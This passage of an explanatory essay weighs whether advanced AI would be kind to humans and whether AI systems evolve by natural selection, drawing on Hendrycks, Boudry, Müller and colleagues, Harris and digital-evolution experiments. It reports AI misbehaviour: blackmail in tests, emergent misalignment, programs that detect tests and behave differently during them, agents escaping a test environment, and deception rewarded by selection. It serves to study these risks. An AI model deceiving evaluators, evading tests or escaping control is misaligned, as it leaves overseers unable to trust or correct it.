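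Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) offers historical support. Homicide rates in western Europe fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to around one. Governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, and later passed laws against cruelty to animals. Pinker gives reason some of the credit, along with stronger states, trade and the spread of reading. Critics dispute his claims about war, because a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths. Human brains changed very little over these centuries, so the history shows that intelligent beings can become kinder as their institutions and ideas change, but not that greater intelligence would make them kinder still.

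Singer's argument also begins with people who need to persuade their equals. Farmers don't have to justify themselves to chickens, and a much more powerful AI might not have to justify itself to humans. It could understand that people suffer without treating this as a reason to help them.

### Does kindness depend on human evolution?

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human kindness arose from conditions that AI is unlikely to share. Kind people had more children, presumably because they were easier to trust and made better allies. But an agent could get the same advantages by earning a reputation for honesty or by letting others inspect how it thinks.

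An agent that came to care about its allies might still not show it in ways that people would recognise as kindness. Human kindness comes with limits on patience, a sense of which kinds of cheating matter, and a tendency to be corrupted by power. Small differences in these traits could produce very different behaviour. Empathy may also depend on how human brains work. If people use the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with a different design might predict another's pain accurately without feeling anything similar.

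Soares also doubts that kindness would survive an AI's reflection on its own values. Suppose an AI is kind only to people it can see, and notices that this is inconsistent. It might extend its kindness to everyone, as Singer would hope, or abandon kindness altogether. Either change would resolve the inconsistency, so reasoning alone doesn't determine which it chooses.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Niceness is unnatural* point out that designers could study how empathy works in people and build something that does the same job, without repeating human evolution. One also suggests that an agent that already valued other people, and approved of doing so, would avoid changing itself in ways that removed this concern. That would protect an AI's kindness, but designers would first have to make it kind. Another commenter proposes the title "Niceness is contingent", since niceness is common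 in nature.

### How people treat animals

Humans' treatment of less intelligent species is the only large-scale test of these arguments. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and farmers raise most of those in crowded industrial sheds. Many people who eat meat believe that cruelty to animals is wrong.

People have also made sacrifices for animals they could easily have killed. By the mid-twentieth century, whalers had reduced many humpback populations to a small fraction of their former size. Governments then restricted hunting and later agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling, and most of those populations have recovered strongly. Petroleum and vegetable oils had already replaced whale oil in most of its uses, so sparing whales cost far less than it would have a century earlier.

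Both outcomes make sense if people care only a little about animals. Suppose someone gives an animal's interests a hundredth of the weight of their own. They will spare it a harm of 100 units only if they lose less than 1 unit by doing so. They may then spare a whale but kill a chicken, even if they care equally about both, because cheap chicken is harder to give up than whale oil.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI may be "at least somewhat 'nice'" to humans, much as humans are to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*. A little concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them if doing so took few resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth's share to people. An AI confined to the Earth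 would have to give up much more.

Concern can also harm those it is meant to benefit. People like flat faces, so breeders who love dogs have produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

### Generosity and hostility between groups

Kindness within a group can evolve together with hostility towards outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members per generation. Each simulated person was either altruistic or not towards their own group, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them ("parochial").

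In the model, an altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to a total of 0.026, and hostile people miss this gain. Altruism and hostility therefore both leave an individual worse off, and neither survives without the other.

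War allows altruism and hostility to outsiders to spread together. Only parochial altruists fight, since the others are either tolerant or unwilling to risk death for the group. Hostile groups are more likely to go to war when one has a much larger share of fighters than the other. About 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If a group with 80 per cent fighters defeats one with 60 per cent, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' offspring replace them. Each fighter would still leave more offspring on average by refusing to fight. But groups with more parochial altruists usually win, so much of the benefit of victory goes to other parochial altruists.

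The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type | Tolerant but not altruistic | Parochial and altruistic |
| Share who are parochial altruists | 4% | About two-thirds |
| Share of encounters that are hostile | 24% | About three-quarters |

A population could switch between these states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, 3.6 per cent of people died in war each generation, less than a third of the researchers' estimate for early humans. War and parochial altruism became less common when groups were larger or more people migrated between them. But Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for these behaviours exist, and they note that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

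Generosity towards one's own group is therefore weak evidence of goodwill towards others. The peaceful state offers a different reason for hope. Most people in it are not altruistic, but they tolerate other groups because they gain from dealing with them.

Bonobos show that groups can be generous towards each other too. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, observed 31 adults from two communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo over two years. The communities met 95 times, once for two weeks, according to The New York Times (2023), and the researchers found no sign that members of the two communities had produced offspring together. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10 per cent of more than 3,700 grooming interactions and 6 per cent of food shares were between communities. Only 14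 per cent of bonobos that shared food with an outsider had the favour returned during the study.

This generosity was selective. Bonobos that cooperated most within their own community also cooperated most with outsiders, and they chose cooperative outsiders as partners. Some of the cooperation was aggressive, and 15 per cent of alliances against a third bonobo included members of both communities. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found that females regularly joined outsiders to attack males, but alliances within a community mostly targeted outsiders.

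*A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious attack between the same two communities in August 2024. Several females and a male attacked a mother from the other community, who was separated from her 52-day-old infant. The infant died the next day in the care of one of the attackers, the first recorded infant death of this kind in bonobos. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and the researchers think its death was a by-product of the attack.

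*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference in how often chimpanzees and bonobos were aggressive within their groups, based on 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. But encounters between wild chimpanzee groups are mostly hostile, according to *Characterization of Pan social systems reveals in-group/out-group distinction and out-group tolerance* (Samuni, Langergraber and Surbeck, 2022).

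Greater intelligence probably doesn't explain why bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees, because the two species seem to have similar mental abilities. Bryon and colleagues describe more likely causes, including a steadier food supply and the absence of gorillas, which compete with chimpanzees for food. This supports LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence doesn't determine how aggressive a species is. It counts equally against the hope that intelligence alone makes a species tolerant.

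### Could AI see humans as parents?

*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the companion website to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against expecting AI to care for humans because humans created it. Almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but offspring care for their parents in only a few species. Humans do so partly because grown children could help raise their siblings, and because grandparents could pass on knowledge and look after grandchildren. Looking after parents therefore helped people's genes to survive, but AI has no such family history.

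The website adds that an AI might develop a distorted form of filial love. It could keep people alive against their will, or make one last generation comfortable while preventing them from having children. These examples show that people might not like the result even if an AI cared about them, though they aren't predictions.

### Hinton's maternal instinct

In August 2025, Hinton proposed reversing these roles and building AI with something like a maternal instinct. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that "a mother being controlled by her baby" is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton expects most such AI mothers to keep their instinct, because removing it might let their children die. This resembles the reply that a kind AI would avoid changes that made it less kind.

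The proposal requires AI to share the motive but not the evolutionary history behind it, so the absence of shared genes doesn't rule the proposal out. The bonobo attack offers limited support. The female who took the infant carried it for a day and held it to her nipples, though it was unrelated to her and came from the other community. Gareta García and colleagues suggest that the brain circuits for maternal care, which are similar across mammals, can quickly respond to a stranger's baby. But this female may have had no milk, nobody saw her return the infant to its mother, and her care didn't save it.

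A baby also has very little control over its mother. Crying may get it fed, but she decides what it eats and where it goes. In 2026 Hinton said that we need AI mothers rather than assistants because "you can't fire your mother", according to TechCentral.ie. But people couldn't dismiss an AI mother that misjudged what was good for them. They might also remain dependent on an AI indefinitely, whereas babies grow up and take charge of their own lives.

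Mothers usually favor their own children, too. A mother may harm others to protect her child, and an AI devoted to one user or country could do the same. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine, but the proposal would work equally well with a father. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to build such an instinct. Hinton himself said he didn't know how, according to Entrepreneur.

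### Learning concern from human writing

Language models may acquire some human concern without anyone designing an instinct for it. Heylighen argues that they learn values along with facts, because people's writing reflects what they approve of. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong", because people usually continue it that way. Further training rewards answers that people like. If this is right, a model could learn to value human life without the ancestors, relatives or childhood that led humans to value it. Heylighen cites studies in which models that reason better also do better on moral dilemmas.

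Those results show that models can identify what people consider right, but not that they will act on it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, even though it could have explained why blackmail was wrong. Heylighen also notes that training models to please their users can make them too agreeable, and that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions.

Learned concern can also be fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, sometimes including that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when, in the training examples, a teacher asked for the flawed code for a class. The model seems to have learned something general about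 how to treat people from the apparent intention behind the code.

People also apply different standards to different beings in their writing. They usually condemn killing humans, but they have written countless recipes for chicken. A model that learned both standards would probably apply the first to humans, as the texts do. A more powerful successor that reflected on those standards might question why humans, as the less intelligent beings, should receive the protection that people denied to chickens. It could conclude that both deserve concern, as Singer does, or that neither does.

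## Are AI systems already evolving by natural selection?

Even if a model learned concern for people from human writing, that concern might not last if models without it spread faster. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this is likely in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish because selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

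### Variation, copying and competition

Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt models to different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing models, or reuse designs and data when they train new ones from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because customers prefer cheap, accurate ones and competitors imitate them.

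The traits that help an AI system spread may not be good for people. A system can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful. People reward a model for answers they believe are right, so training can teach it to repeat their mistakes. Being hard to switch off also helps a system spread, because a company that uses two AI systems will more readily drop the one its daily work can continue without.

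Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system's motive. An AI that puts someone out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. His conclusion therefore covers ordinary automation as well as deliberate deception, and evidence that AI is automating work doesn't show that it is deliberately deceiving people.

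Hendrycks expects the worse traits to spread because of competition. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. Firms that loosen such limits, or stop paying people to check their agents' work, will tend to take market share from firms that don't. He expects similar pressure between countries. Careful developers can't prevent this by themselves, because others can still build less restricted agents.

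He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Modern language models learn from huge amounts of text, and their makers don't fully understand how they work. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. The change from Deep Blue to language models shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that newer systems are more selfish.

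### Why Hendrycks doubts that cooperation would protect humans

Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that support cooperation in nature and expects most of them to help AI systems cooperate with one another but not with humans. Reciprocity would last only while humans had something to offer AI systems. Kin selection might even turn AI systems against humans, since they would have far more in common with each other than with humans. He points out that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI, and would not want AI to treat them the way humans treat cows. Competition between groups would favour groups that included humans only if the humans made them more effective.

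He also doubts that AI would become kinder by reasoning about morality. That would require reason to be able to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for humans, and AI to act on them. An AI trying to maximize pleasure in the world might decide that digital minds could produce more of it than humans with the same space and energy.

Hendrycks has more hope for measures that people would have to design, such as better training incentives, something like a conscience inside the AI, and institutions in which cooperative agents band together against exploitative ones.

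### What a formal model would need to include

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80 per cent without a formal model. Cowen wants a model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AI systems that please them. He argues that few people look for ruthless assistants, so AI would at first evolve to please its users. He also wants the model to include contracts that reward an AI for its results, like those employers use for staff they can't constantly watch. If an AI stopped working properly, people might stop investing in it.

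Both of these controls depend on people noticing when an AI serves them badly, which is harder if it only appears useful. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't require genes, can show how much this matters. Let z be 1 for a system with some harmful trait and 0 for a system without it, and let w be the number of copies a system leaves. The share of systems with the trait then changes by

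[Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w

The first term, the covariance, is positive if systems with the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change in the trait between a system and its copies, such as when retraining removes it.

Suppose half of all systems have the trait and leave 1.2 copies each, while the rest leave 1. Without retraining, the covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the share with the trait rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation. If retraining removes the trait from a tenth of the copies that inherit it, the second term is −0.06 and the share falls to 49.1 per cent. It keeps falling towards 40 per cent, where selection and retraining balance. To eliminate the trait, retraining must, in every generation, remove it from more than a sixth of the copies that inherit it.

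| Copies left by a system with the trait, if others leave 1 | Share of its copies developers must correct to eliminate the trait |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | More than 5% |
| 1.2 | More than 17% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 10 | More than 90% |

Developers could therefore control a trait that gives a small advantage even if they often failed to detect it. But they would have to detect a trait that let systems copy themselves freely almost every time it appeared.

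### The comparison with domestication

The harmful traits in the table increase the number of copies, but Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfishness would. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection in a way that includes breeding, then predicts results typical only of blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich think the key question is who controls reproduction. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they escape that control. People decided which language models to build and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect people to reject systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

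They also argue that AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution, in which organisms inherit small, undirected changes from their parents. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and a company can survive by copying a rival's better design, whereas an animal can't easily acquire its competitor's genes. Such copying makes it less likely that one AI lineage will replace all the others, but it could also spread a profitable but harmful trait to every company.

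Hendrycks anticipated this objection and argues in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because competition limits what people can choose. If a company selects an AI to become more competitive, he thinks this can easily be interpreted as natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because a poor safety record could ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would lower its standards.

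However, airline passengers demand safety because they are on the plane. A firm that uses AI to mislead people may profit from the AI's deceptiveness, so it won't discourage that trait as a customer. Regulation or the threat of lawsuits would have to discourage it instead. Boudry and Friederich accept that this may be harder for AI than for nuclear reactors, since AI has many more uses and can fail in less predictable ways.

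Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that domesticated AI can be dangerous, for example if an army breeds it for killing. A clever AI could undermine human control by hiding its selfishness until people had selected it. They reply that this objection assumes the AI is already selfish. Natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it. But the first selfish behaviour could have another source, such as instrumental reasoning or the imitation of human writing. If developers then removed only the systems they caught, selection would favour those that hid their selfishness best.

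### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), warned that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist.

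Müller and colleagues call human-controlled selection the "breeder" scenario and uncontrolled selection the "ecosystem" scenario. Simple programs already compete without human control inside closed experiments such as Tierra. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that advanced AI is already evolving this way, but they think it is getting close.

One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents that write computer code. It picks an agent, uses a language model to produce a new version, and tests whether that version is useful. Some changes make the agents better at producing further changes. Boudry responds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents leave offspring. So although AI supplies much of the variation in this system, people still set the standard for selection.

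Boudry also quotes and answers the trio's objections to the comparison with domestication. The first is that nobody has central control over AI once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone can then copy and modify the model. The original developer may select for obedience, but online platforms may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

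Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without a common plan. People have bred dogs in many directions, and he thinks a similar variety of aims makes it less likely that every AI lineage will become selfish. He adds that if criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

The variety of aims offers less protection if the same trait serves many of them. An advertiser, a fraudster and a political campaign may want different things, but all could benefit from an AI that gets past filters. Boudry may be right about where the harm comes from, but that doesn't reduce it.

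### Selecting something more capable than its breeders

The second objection is that farmers breed animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. According to Müller and colleagues, this closes "the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money could use greater ability to avoid supervision, if it had a reason to. The chess example shows that capability alone doesn't create such a reason, as LeCun and Zador also argued, but not that people could still detect one in a much more capable agent.

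In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Judging it this way could miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. With a million uses a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

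Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species become feral, also reports that domestication has unintended effects. These effects could usually spread only as fast as the plant or animal multiplied, whereas a company can give millions of people a new model on the same day.

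The two sides also disagree about whether current AI deceives people in a sense that matters for evolution. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over humans, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with inherited changes. Boudry thinks language models only imitate the deception they find in human writing. A moth's deceptive markings evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce, but he says a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone.

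That seems too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, and developers keep the versions users prefer, then misleading people can help a version survive, even if the flattery began as imitation. Humans still control this selection, and developers can reverse it. Boudry notes that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, and he cites evidence that newer models score better on tests of alignment, the degree to which models act as intended. Those scores are reassuring only if the tests can detect deception.

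### What if control failed?

Everyone in the exchange agrees that uncontrolled selection of AI would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably escape or be released eventually. They disagree about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they accept that this ability did not evolve. They also argue that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

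Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics but expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have competed with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He admits that humans exterminated many large mammals, but says feral AI would face other AI systems that people had bred to be helpful.

But computer viruses are an imperfect precedent. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most don't mutate, so they copy themselves but don't evolve. AI agents that could rewrite their own code might adapt much faster. Boudry's expectation also depends on the defending AI systems remaining both capable and obedient.

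A reader's comment under his essay suggests another source of protection. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited traits that humans selected. AI that escaped might likewise keep some of its obedience. How long that lasted would depend on how much obedience slowed the AI's spread and how quickly new generations appeared.

Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators shouldn't wait for scientific certainty. Boudry objects that excessive caution also causes harm, and gives the example of people who died from air pollution because countries avoided nuclear power. His objection matters less for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, than for broader limits on useful AI.

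Any such rule needs a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for an assessment of whether an AI system and the tools around it could form an evolving population. They would check five things:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, code or other parts persist in later versions
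- whether it has ways to produce such changes
- whether rewards, sales, survival or other pressures favour some versions
- whether it has access to the internet, computing resources, robots or institutions

Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of these parts and keep the ability to revoke any version. They say agents should not be able to rent their own cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules would be easier to check than a general ban on dangerous evolution, but they are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or copying would be too much.

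### Who makes the changes and who decides what is copied?

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) doubts that natural selection has much influence on AI so far. He argues that several of its usual ingredients are absent or limited, including mortality, reproduction, large populations of variants and a regular source of truly new variation. Selection cannot act on a million running copies of one model if they are all the same. Withdrawing a model also differs from death, because the company can keep the weights and bring the model back later.

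Selection can occur even when some of these are missing. A variant can become relatively rare without dying if others are copied faster. It also doesn't have to reproduce unaided, since many flowers evolve even though they need bees to reproduce. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans until they replicate completely without human intervention, but selection can act on them before then. Estep's list is better evidence that selection on AI is weak than that it is absent.

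People still direct most of the variation in AI systems, but AI is doing more of the work. Estep cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether to accept the code. Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. On a smaller scale, Rana and Singh describe an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

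Control over copying has shifted much less. Developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and users decide which to run or modify. A reader who disagreed with Boudry pointed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control over the agents' behavior, but it would become uncontrolled selection only if agents that escaped left more altered copies than those that didn't.

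An AI lineage can also gain resources without seeking them. Estep argues that the people who control AI already do much of what a self-interested AI would do for itself. They protect it from attack, improve it and supply it with money, chips and energy, because it helps them reach their own goals. Cattle spread across the world for a similar reason, without any drive to dominate farmers. Unlike cattle, AI may also take over some human decisions, which Estep expects people to hand over gradually.

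AI systems are therefore evolving in Lewontin's minimal sense, but mainly through human-controlled selection under commercial and military pressure. The evidence doesn't show that advanced AI is already evolving without human control, which would require AI systems to obtain their own computing resources and keep changed copies running even when people wanted to stop them.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even this would lead to blind evolution, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would plan its own development. Planning might replace random variation. But if several such systems competed for the same chips and energy, those that planned to expand could still displace those that planned to leave room for others.

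## What behaviour does selection favour in digital populations?

If AI systems competed for chips and energy, selection would favour whichever traits helped them leave more copies. The covariance term of the Price equation measures this effect, and the second term measures changes between a system and its copies.

Even a small advantage compounds over many generations. Suppose half of all AI systems deceive their evaluators, who therefore copy them 1.2 times as often as the rest. If every copy inherits the trait, the deceptive share rises to about 55 per cent after one generation, 86 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after twenty.

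The equation doesn't explain why a trait spreads. Deceptive systems might leave more copies only because they also happen to be better at their work, and their share would rise just as fast as if deception itself had helped.

The two terms help separate selection among systems from training within one system. Training changes a system or its successor, so its effect belongs in the second term. Suppose half the systems are honest and half are deceptive, and both kinds leave equally many copies, but training for sales makes 2 per cent of the honest systems' copies deceptive. The deceptive share then rises from 50 to 51 per cent without selection among systems. Developers would have to change the training to prevent this, since choosing different systems to copy wouldn't help.

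### AI systems that design their successors

If the trait is fitness itself, the first term is the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. Average fitness therefore can't fall as long as copies are exact and each type's fitness stays the same. The biologist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930. But changes during copying can outweigh selection. A type that leaves 2 copies, 40 per cent of which work, will lose to one that leaves 1.2 copies, 90 per cent of which work.

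An AI that designed its own successor could change almost everything in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this process as a tree of programs, where each program branches to those it might design next, with a probability for each branch. In this model, people can't control what a program designs, but they control selection by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive, which determines its fitness.

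Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, which is always less fit, people have no better alternative to select. A fit program may also have unfit descendants. Suppose design A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.5, while design B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice the size of B's. After ten, B's line has grown to about 38 times its original size, and A's has shrunk to less than a hundredth. A line's eventual success depends on its long-run growth rate, which Harris calls its lineage exponent.

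He proves that average fitness will approach the highest level any design can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only copies of itself, so a good design survives even if all attempts to improve it fail. For example, a locked design with a fitness of 1.2 gains 9 per cent per generation on rivals that average 1.1. If the two groups start at equal size, the locked copies outnumber their rivals by about 77 to 1 after 50 generations.

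A weaker condition is that each program has at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that long-run growth won't fall below η times the maximum. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can remain a large share of the population even when locking occurs.

Locking can preserve harmful traits as well as useful ones. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of an AI's real ability and its success at deceiving evaluators. If locking occurs and fitness has an upper limit, both ability and deception approach their highest reachable values. Suppose ability can contribute at most 1.5 to fitness and deception at most 0.3. The most able honest system then has a fitness of 1.5, while an equally able system that is also as deceptive as possible has 1.8, or 1.2 times as much. This is the same advantage as in the first example.

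This result assumes that an AI can inherit ability and deception independently, so that having more of one doesn't mean having less of the other. If the most deceptive designs could get only 1.1 from ability, their total would be 1.4 and the honest system would win. Evaluators could also reverse the result by catching deception often enough that it lowered fitness. The model therefore shows what happens when deception raises fitness, but it doesn't estimate how often that will be the case.

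Even a population with high average fitness may be dangerous. If 99.99 per cent of a million systems behave well, a hundred don't, and one of those might cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that expected benefits to humans settle at the level associated with maximum fitness only under certain conditions, including that no system can do unlimited harm.

As a remedy, he proposes limiting fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Systems would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that they might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. The remedy would also be hard to apply to work such as giving personal advice, where it takes judgement to tell whether the AI did well.

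Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do. They also can't combine code from different lines, although real developers often borrow from each other.

### Parasites and hidden abilities in digital evolution

Simpler programs have evolved in experiments where nobody judged them individually. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer called Tierra. Random mutations altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system generally deleted the oldest programs first, but programs that made errors tended to be deleted sooner.

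Parasites soon evolved. One was only 45 instructions long because it had lost its copying code, and it used a neighbour's instead. If copying time depends only on length, it could make almost 1.8 copies in the time its host made one. But it couldn't reproduce without hosts nearby, so spreading could leave it with too few hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to take over the parasites' processing time and use it to copy themselves.

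Ray wrote Tierra's first program and its rules, but he didn't choose which variants survived. Selection favoured programs that copied themselves quickly, including by exploiting other programs. Tierra's programs didn't have to be useful to anyone, so they are a poor guide to systems that survive by pleasing customers.

Researchers have more influence over selection in Avida, a later system in which they can give programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. In a 2014 study, Luis Zaman and colleagues added parasites that took processing time from their hosts. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same operations, so hosts could escape by evolving new ones. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites came to perform more complex operations than hosts that evolved alone. The infection rule made complexity a useful defence, although the researchers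 had not set it as a goal for each host.

Another Avida experiment is directly relevant to Harris's remedy. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop mutations from making his programs copy themselves faster. He had the system test each new mutant in a separate environment and remove it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speed levelled off for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the programs had evolved to detect the test from its inputs and stop copying themselves during it.

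He then used the same kind of random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. The programs evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. These programs were far too simple to intend any deception. The test was also automatic and objective, so removing human judgement doesn't remove the advantage of behaving differently during a test.

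### Cooperation across generations of language-model agents

Experiments with language models have selected for success in games. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could donate some of its resource, and the other received twice the amount donated. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect repayment from the recipient. But donors could see how recipients had treated others, so a generous agent might gain from its reputation.

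After each game, the six agents with the most resources went on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those built on GPT-4o became less trusting. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups scored between the two but didn't reliably improve. The Claude groups did even better when agents could spend resources to punish others, but the GPT-4o and Gemini groups did not. Results also varied between groups built on the same model.

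All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also selected strategies written in ordinary language and left the underlying models unchanged. Cooperation might have risen because generous agents survived, or because Claude tended to make strategies more generous when it revised them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged they couldn't rule out the second explanation, which corresponds to the second term of the Price equation.

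*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* deals with this problem by adding a comparison without selection. If cooperation rose by 30 percentage points when the richest agents survived and by 25 when chance decided who survived, selection would explain only about 5 points of the rise. The agents also aren't told the rules of the market, so they can't plan around them.

Later studies suggest that the winning behaviour depends on the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used agents that wrote programs to play for them. The population started with equal numbers of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply tried to maximise their payoffs, all built on the model Kimi-K2. Types with higher payoffs then became more common. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit for tat is effective and easy to program. In the Coin Game, which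 requires players to reason about space and time, the payoff maximisers took over, so neither cooperative nor deceptive agents had a general advantage.

*CoopEval* (2026) applied selection to different models. In one simulation, the population began with equal shares of each model, but GPT-4o and two others were eventually outcompeted. This resembles customers choosing between AI products more than an experiment with a single model does, though people also choose products for reasons unrelated to how well they play games.

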